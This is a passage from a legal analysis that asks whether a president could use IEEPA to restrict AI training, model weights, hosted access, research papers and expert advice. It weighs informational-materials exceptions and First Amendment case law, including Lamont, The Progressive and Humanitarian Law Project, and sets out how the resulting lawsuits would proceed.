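An audience's right to receive speech does not depend on who produced it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the case about the *Peking Review*, the Supreme Court held that requiring the addressee to request the magazine in writing burdened his First Amendment rights, since many people would hesitate to tell the government they wanted communist propaganda. The Court did not need to decide whether the Chinese publisher had any rights. An American who uses a Chinese company's hosted chatbot is in a similar position to the addressee.

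Barthold considers this the best argument for protecting AI output. He also cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller for possessing an obscene book. If booksellers were liable for every book on their shelves, they would stock fewer, and the public would have less to read. By the same reasoning, an AI provider can argue that a burden on its service also burdens its customers.

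One objection is that people, not an AI, wrote the *Peking Review*. Barthold admits that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as the counterpart of someone's right to speak, but he cites other passages that value information for its own sake. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued against Character Technologies that free speech law should follow copyright law, which does not protect works that no human created. But copyright does not protect bare facts either, and in *Sorrell*, the pharmacy records case, the Supreme Court said that creating and disseminating information is speech.

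A judge who accepts the listener's right might still enforce it weakly. According to Lawfare, courts will probably be deferential, often applying intermediate scrutiny, when only tools or listeners are at stake. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had kept out of the country. The Supreme Court acknowledged their interest but upheld the exclusion under a lenient test, which Judge Sprizzo later applied in ruling against ABC in the Pan American Games case. The government would ask for that test if it cut Americans off from a foreign AI service. The users would answer that *Lamont* fits better because nobody is asking to enter the country.

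The listener's right is much less useful for exports. Foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, so an American provider could not rely on the rights of its customers there. It would have to claim the answers as its own expression, the claim that Barrett's doubts weaken most. IEEPA's informational materials exception does not depend on whether the recipient has First Amendment rights.

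### Answers sent abroad

A chatbot's answer can be information even if it is nobody's speech. ChatGPT's account of the corn rootworm may express nothing that anyone at OpenAI thinks, but an entomologist in Brazil could learn from it. The government could cite the Justice Department's 2025 definition, which covers only expressive material, and add that Conway doubted whether a chatbot's output is expressive. That argument would be hard to win for prose, because Congress listed publications first and did not require human authorship. It would be stronger for working computer code. For prose, the developer's main difficulty is OFAC's rule on unfinished works.

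Suppose a research firm in Chicago uses a model to write a report on copper prices, checks it and offers it for sale. A trading company in Tehran buys a copy and receives it by email. The report existed before the buyer appeared, every customer gets the same text, and since 1994 the exception has applied regardless of medium. Copper prices are not the kind of technology that Commerce controls, so the "otherwise controlled" limit should not apply, though it might if the report explained how to build a uranium centrifuge. The exception should therefore protect the sale. If the trading company had commissioned the report, OFAC's rule would remove that protection, however quickly the model wrote it.

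Suppose a law firm in Lisbon pays for a subscription to a model that runs on servers in Oregon, and a president forbids American providers to serve foreign customers. A lawyer at the firm later asks the model for a summary of the rules on marine insurance, and the model writes one. The summary did not exist when the firm subscribed or when the lawyer asked for it, so a court that applied OFAC's rule as written would probably rule for the government.

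The provider's best reply is to compare its output to news wire feeds, which Congress protected by name. The government would answer that a wire service sends the same stories to all its subscribers. In response, the provider could store the marine insurance summary and send it to the next customer who asked the same question, and that customer would receive a finished work.

The rule's aim of keeping American dollars from hostile countries does not apply here either, because an American company that sells answers abroad brings money into the United States. The government would still have a serious reason to keep useful services from a hostile buyer such as an Iranian ministry, but only a weak reason to keep them from a law firm in Lisbon.

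The Commerce Department's claim in June 2026 that access to a model is itself an export could also help the provider. If the provider exports access to the model rather than each answer, what it exports already existed on 1 March, when the law firm subscribed. But the provider would have to persuade the court that access to a model, and not just the text the model produces, is information.

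## A hypothetical order to halt AI development, target by target

No president has issued the order outlined here. It is hypothetical, and broader than a cautious lawyer would make it, so that each clause raises a different legal question. The president declares an emergency over the foreign theft and military use of advanced AI models, invokes IEEPA, and forbids anyone under American jurisdiction to:

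1. train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule;
2. publish, sell, send abroad or bring in the weights of such a model;
3. give customers hosted access to such a model;
4. publish methods for training one;
5. advise or train any foreign person in those methods.

The Commerce Secretary may grant licences, and anyone who breaks the order faces IEEPA's penalties. For each clause, a court would ask whether a foreigner has an interest in the property, whether the informational materials exception applies, and whether the First Amendment applies and how strictly.

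### Training runs

The foreign-interest requirement would probably defeat the ban on purely domestic training. Government lawyers would point to a laboratory's foreign shareholders and customers, and could cite *Bernstein*, in which Judge Patel found a foreign interest in encryption software without saying who held it. But most large American companies have some foreign shareholder or customer, so accepting this argument would give the president control over much of the economy. *Learning Resources*, which held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, makes judges less likely to accept it.

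The foreign-interest requirement is easy to meet when a foreign fund owns the data centre or a foreign laboratory rents the chips. The informational materials exception covers imports and exports of information, and a lease of computing hardware is neither. The tenant could cite *Marland*, which blocked the TikTok bans because of their effect on what users could exchange, but a limit on computing time affects specific information less directly than a ban on hosting videos does.

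A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a computing limit, if it applied the First Amendment at all. The government would rely on *Arcara*, the bookshop case, and the developer on *Minneapolis Star*, the ink-tax case. Minnesota had exempted the first $100,000 of ink and paper each year, so only a few large publishers paid, and the Supreme Court counted that against the state. A threshold of 10^26 operations would also affect only a few large developers. The government could justify its threshold better than Minnesota justified its exemption, because larger runs tend to produce more capable models, while Minnesota's only justification was that it wanted an equitable tax system.

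### Weights

A foreign customer who buys a closed weights file has an interest in it. A developer who posts the file for free could argue that nobody abroad has an interest in it, although Patel's reading contradicts this. Transfers inside the United States, such as from a laboratory to an American cloud company, would usually fall outside IEEPA. An Indian engineer's work on the weights in San Francisco would usually fall outside it too, because she owns no part of them. The president would need export control law to keep her from accessing the file.

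If weights are information, there is a good argument that the exception covers a finished file, even under *Amirnazmi*, which upheld the "fully created" rule. For closed weights, the government would rely on the "otherwise controlled" limit, as Judge Patel did in *Bernstein*, and argue that the limit now refers to ECRA. That limit does not apply to published or imported weights.

The outcome of a First Amendment challenge would depend on the court. In Ohio, a developer could cite *Junger*, which protected source code and required evidence of real harm. In New Jersey, the Third Circuit's 2026 decision in *Defense Distributed* would first require the developer to prove that the file communicates something. The government would cite *Corley*, which upheld a ban on a DVD-unlocking program because of what the program did. It could also cite *United States v. Alavi* (2008), in which an engineer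 accused of unlawfully exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech but failed to get the indictment dismissed.

### Hosted access

A foreign customer's subscription supplies the required foreign interest. The exception's protection is doubtful because the model has not written its answers when the customer pays, and *Amirnazmi* allowed OFAC to regulate unfinished works. The provider would cite *Marland*, where the court treated a platform as a means of wide circulation without considering when each video was made. The First Amendment would help the provider little, because foreigners abroad generally have no rights under it, and in *Garcia* a judge declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's words as speech. Americans who use a foreign service could rely on *Lamont*, which protected the right to receive foreign propaganda.

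IEEPA does not cover an American provider's service to American customers, but a ban on serving foreigners might still end that service, as the June 2026 letter did with Anthropic's models. American customers who lost access could sue over their own loss, and the government would blame the provider's lack of identity checks.

The Lawfare article that defends safety laws against free speech objections still accepts a First Amendment concern about "overly onerous restrictions on tools for expression". A duty to add safeguards would be easier to defend against that concern than a complete ban.

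### Research papers

The order's ban on publishing methods is its weakest clause. If a professor in Michigan posts her own paper online, nobody abroad has an interest in it, so the order could not reach it. A Canadian co-author would create a foreign interest, but the informational materials exception would then protect the paper. Congress's list of exempt materials begins with "publications," and a finished paper satisfies the "fully created" rule. The exception's limit for "otherwise controlled" materials does not apply because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exclude published research.

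The exception does not cover acts that the Espionage Act forbids, so the government might classify the research and then invoke that exclusion. But the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which leaves out a private laboratory's own findings. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, restricts data about nuclear weapon design even if a private citizen works it out, and lawyers call such information "born secret".

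The government enforced that rule against a magazine in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (W.D. Wis. 1979). *The Progressive* had commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 it sent his article to the Department of Energy to have the technical details checked. Officials offered to help rewrite the secret parts, but the magazine said it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on 8 March. Judge Warren stopped publication the next day and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which he believed was the first of its kind in American history.

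Warren did not think that Morland had written a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article could save a medium-sized country time by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He gave the example of French physicists who overlooked a simple point about chain reactions in the late 1930s, an error nobody noticed for about a year. He reasoned that if he wrongly silenced the magazine, someone could correct the mistake later, but wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war. He called this the "disparity of risk".

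The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case. Warren answered that those papers were historical and that the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment. He thought the "most vital" difference was that a specific statute forbade disclosing bomb designs. He also concluded that the harm would have justified an injunction even without a statute.

In June the defendants argued that the information was already public. Two government reports describing the key concepts had been on open shelves at the Los Alamos library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. In a second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren ruled that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and that the newspaper and magazine articles the defendants cited were too vague to match Morland's. Other newspapers published the information anyway,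 the government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc* in MTSU's encyclopedia of the First Amendment. No appeals court ruled on the injunction.

A government defending clause 4 could use Warren's account of lost time, because a paper on training methods also saves a rival months of failed experiments. But no statute restricts AI research as the Atomic Energy Act restricts bomb designs, and IEEPA gives no power over trade in publications. Warren also had a single manuscript before him, and an affidavit from the physicist Hans Bethe saying that it described the essential design of thermonuclear weapons. Clause 4 would ban a whole subject before anyone had read the papers, many of which would help a hospital train a model to read scans as much as they would help an army. Warren saw no reason why the public needed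 technical details to debate nuclear secrecy, but a ban on AI research would stop scientists from checking companies' safety claims.

Mark and Scher call classifying AI research a classic prior restraint. They argue that labelling research as secret does not by itself stop anyone from publishing it, so the government would have to go to court and prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They found no clear precedent for restraining publication because of speculative risks, even existential ones. If the government instead prosecuted the author after publication, a public trial might reveal more of the secret.

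In 2025 they thought nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The government could now offer stronger evidence, such as the exploit that Fable 5 wrote for Amazon's researchers, but the exploit shows what one model can do and is weak evidence about any paper. A judge might still forbid a single paper if the government proved that it gave precise instructions for a catastrophic weapon. That order would rest on the narrow exception Warren used, and the government could seek it without IEEPA.

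### Expert help to foreign parties

An engineer who published nothing could still fly abroad and coach a foreign laboratory. Her contract gives the laboratory an interest, and OFAC treats consulting as a service outside the informational materials exception. If she argued that the First Amendment protects her because she only talks, the government's best answer would be the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010).

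Congress had made it a crime to give "material support" to foreign groups that the government designates as terrorist. *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact* quotes the definition, which covers money and lodging but also "training" and "expert advice or assistance". The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a designated group, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. An appeals court had found several of the terms unconstitutionally vague, according to *United States of America, Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* in the Red Cross's legal casebook.

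The Supreme Court upheld the ban by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts rejected the government's request for intermediate scrutiny and applied a more demanding test, because whether the teachers broke the law depended on what they said. According to EBSCO's summary, he reasoned that even peaceful help "frees up other resources" that a group can use for violence. He also deferred to the judgement of Congress and the president about the danger.

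ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Upholds Law Banning Even Peaceful Support for Terrorist Groups* quotes two limits that Roberts placed on the ruling. The Court did not approve a ban on independent speech, even speech that benefits terrorists, or suggest that Congress could extend the ban to domestic organisations. Justice Breyer thought the law harmed free speech "gravely and without adequate justification".

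Under the first limit, clause 5 could stop an engineer from advising a banned client privately but not from publishing the same advice for everyone. A ban on coaching a named military laboratory in a hostile country would probably survive. But the clause as drafted covers every foreign client, including a hospital in Toronto, and neither Congress nor the president has found that any help to such clients contributes to violence. In 2025 a federal judge in Maine temporarily blocked enforcement of IEEPA sanctions against the two experts who wanted to advise the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, finding that the sanctions order probably restricted more speech than necessary. So *Humanitarian Law Project* does not apply with full force to every foreign client covered by an IEEPA order.

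Mark and Scher would extend the case to defend licensing of open-weight releases. They note that the justices did not require proof of an imminent attack, and conclude that a future danger can be serious enough to justify a restriction. They expect judges to find the spread of biological weapons more persuasive than the fear of losing control of a model. But they ignore that Roberts excluded independent speech from the ruling, and a developer who posts weights for the whole world is not working with any particular foreign group.

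### The arguments compared

| Target | Foreign interest | Informational materials exception | First Amendment | Government's best argument | Challenger's best argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic training on the developer's own chips | Probably none | Irrelevant, since nothing crosses a border | Intermediate scrutiny at most | Weak: *Bernstein*, on foreign interests in software | Strong: *Learning Resources*, on the limits of IEEPA |
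| Training on chips that foreigners own or rent | Yes | Probably does not apply | Intermediate scrutiny at most | Strong: *Arcara*, on closing a site | Weak: *Marland*, on indirect effects |
| Closed American weights sold abroad | Yes | Doubtful because of the "otherwise controlled" limit | Intermediate scrutiny, if weights are speech | Fairly strong: *Bernstein*, on the limit | Fair: *Amirnazmi*, on mass-produced works |
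| American weights published free | Disputed | Applies if weights are information | Intermediate scrutiny, if weights are speech | Fair: *Corley*, on functional code | Fair: *Junger*, on proof of harm |
| Foreign open weights that Americans download | Depends on the licence | Applies if weights are information | Protects American recipients, if weights are speech | Fair: *Defense Distributed* (2026), on proof of expression | Fairly strong: *Marland*, on imports |
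| Hosted access for foreign customers | Yes | Doubtful because answers are unfinished | Little help to the provider | Fairly strong: *Amirnazmi*, on unfinished works | Fair: *Marland*, on platforms |
| Research papers | Only with a foreign partner | Applies | Prior restraint, almost always invalid | Weak: *The Progressive* | Strong: the Pentagon Papers case |
| Expert help to a named hostile body | Yes | Probably does not apply | Demanding test, which the government can pass | Strong: *Humanitarian Law Project* | Weak: *Bernstein*, on scientific exchange |
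| Expert help to any foreigner | Usually | Disputed | Demanding test | Weak: *Humanitarian Law Project* | Fairly strong: the International Criminal Court case in Maine |

### Drafting choices and their costs

**Chips, power and computing services.** An order aimed at these targets would avoid most arguments about information and speech. *Learning Resources* gives the president some indirect power over domestic laboratories, because the majority named blocking imports as something IEEPA allows, and Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips. An order blocking those imports would slow American developers without mentioning models. The government would have to show that a foreign party still had an interest in the chips when they arrived, and explain how depriving American laboratories of chips deals with a foreign threat.

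However, chips already in the country would keep running, and so would existing models. Developers could also find methods that need less computing. Electricity is harder to reach than chips, because an American utility's contract with an American data centre involves no foreigner. Mark and Scher doubt that the Defense Production Act would fill the gap. They think it might let officials make cloud companies put approved customers first, but Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not restrict them.

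The order could state a purpose unrelated to ideas, such as stopping foreign armies from using models to break into computer networks. That would help under *O'Brien*, the draft-card case, and under Judge Nichols's test in the TikTok litigation, which asks whether officials meant to control information. The supporting memoranda and officials' public remarks would have to be consistent with that purpose, because judges read both.

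But a stated purpose also limits what the order can cover. The government could not easily defend a ban on a large model that is bad at hacking, or explain why it left a smaller and more dangerous one alone. If the president's main reason for a halt is fear that developers will lose control of their models, he would have to leave that reason out of the order because the danger is largely domestic. Challengers would then quote it from his speeches.

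Exempting published papers and code would remove the clause most likely to lose in court and the strongest prior restraint claim against the order. It would also leave researchers free to explain how to build the next model. If the exemption covered weights too, a laboratory could get around the ban on sending its weights abroad by publishing them. The drafters could exempt only weights that were public on the day of the order, but that would leave every existing open model in use.

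They should also define "published". Using the EAR's definition would avoid an argument like the one over the Los Alamos reports.

The order should set deadlines for licences and review. *Freedman* required protections of this kind, and Vagle wants them in any licensing of weights. President Trump took the opposite course in his 2026 executive order on AI. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises that order for relying on broad discretion and seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

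If officials must decide each application within 30 days by published criteria, the halt becomes a licensing system. Some developers will qualify, and a judge would see criteria that nobody could meet as a ban. Officials could instead promise to sue over each release as quickly as the government did in *The Progressive*. It sued within a day of learning that the magazine would publish, and the judge ruled 18 days later after reading affidavits from both sides. Officials would need to have their evidence ready, and they would lose some cases.

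An order with all four features would stand a good chance in court. It would make computing power harder to get, especially for foreign laboratories, but an American company with enough chips could continue training.

### How a lawsuit would run

Developers would be the obvious plaintiffs. American customers could also sue, as Legion LegalTech did over the Anthropic letter. Cloud companies, researchers and foreign laboratories could too, although a foreign laboratory abroad could bring only statutory claims. States might join them, as twelve did in the tariff litigation. Researchers would be the best plaintiffs against the ban on papers, because they would not need a theory about weights to show that the order silences them. Plaintiffs would rather sue in Ohio than in New Jersey because of *Junger*.

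A plaintiff can lose time by choosing the wrong court. In the tariff cases, two small businesses won a preliminary injunction in Washington, but the Supreme Court ordered that case dismissed because only the Court of International Trade could hear it. Five other small businesses and the states had sued in that court, and their victory stood. The Court of International Trade also has exclusive jurisdiction over suits about most embargoes on imported goods, so a developer challenging a ban on chip imports might have to sue there, while researchers challenging clause 4 would sue in a different court.

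The government would probably first argue that the suit was premature, as it did in the International Criminal Court litigation. The plaintiffs would answer that they faced prosecution if they guessed wrong. They could add a Fifth Amendment due process claim if the order took away, without notice or a hearing, a model they already owned.

The order would take effect before any judge saw it, so the plaintiffs would need a preliminary injunction. They would have to show that they were likely to win, that they would suffer harm no later judgment could repair, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favoured them. Courts treat even a short loss of free speech as irreparable. Lost revenue usually does not count unless it threatens the business, as Legion said its losses did.

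In *The Progressive*, by contrast, the government had to seek an injunction and prove its case before the magazine lost its right to publish. A judge who thought an IEEPA order restrained speech could shift the burden of justifying it back to the government, as *Freedman* requires for censorship.

The balance of harms would vary across the order's clauses. A court could let a training run continue on condition that the laboratory kept the weights secure, because it could stop the run again later. It could restore hosted access on similar terms. Publishing weights is irreversible, and the Fifth Circuit counted the irreversibility of publication against the publisher of gun files. A developer might therefore win permission to train a model but have to wait for a final judgment to publish its weights.

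Judges defer to the government more on questions of danger than on the meaning of a statute. The Supreme Court accepted the government's judgements of risk in *Humanitarian Law Project* and again in *TikTok v. Garland*, which upheld the law forcing TikTok's sale. In *Learning Resources*, the Court interpreted IEEPA independently, although the president had declared an emergency and invoked foreign affairs. Plaintiffs would therefore argue first about the foreign-interest requirement and the informational materials exception, which do not depend on the size of the danger. The government would want to focus on danger from the start, relying partly on classified evidence that the plaintiffs would never see.

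Expert evidence might not settle the matter. Warren considered appointing a panel of experts but decided that it would only add more opinions. After reading the affidavits, he concluded that "wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" could disagree completely about the article, and he ruled for the side that feared the greater harm. A judge who took the same approach to AI would almost always favour the government, because it can describe a catastrophe, while the developer can usually describe only delay.

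A trial court win might not help the plaintiffs for some time. Both trial courts in the tariff cases ruled against the government in May 2025, but judges paused those rulings during the appeals. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided in February 2026. A laboratory halted for nine months would lose much of its lead even if it eventually won. The president could also narrow or withdraw the order before a final decision, and the case might end without a ruling, as Legion's did.
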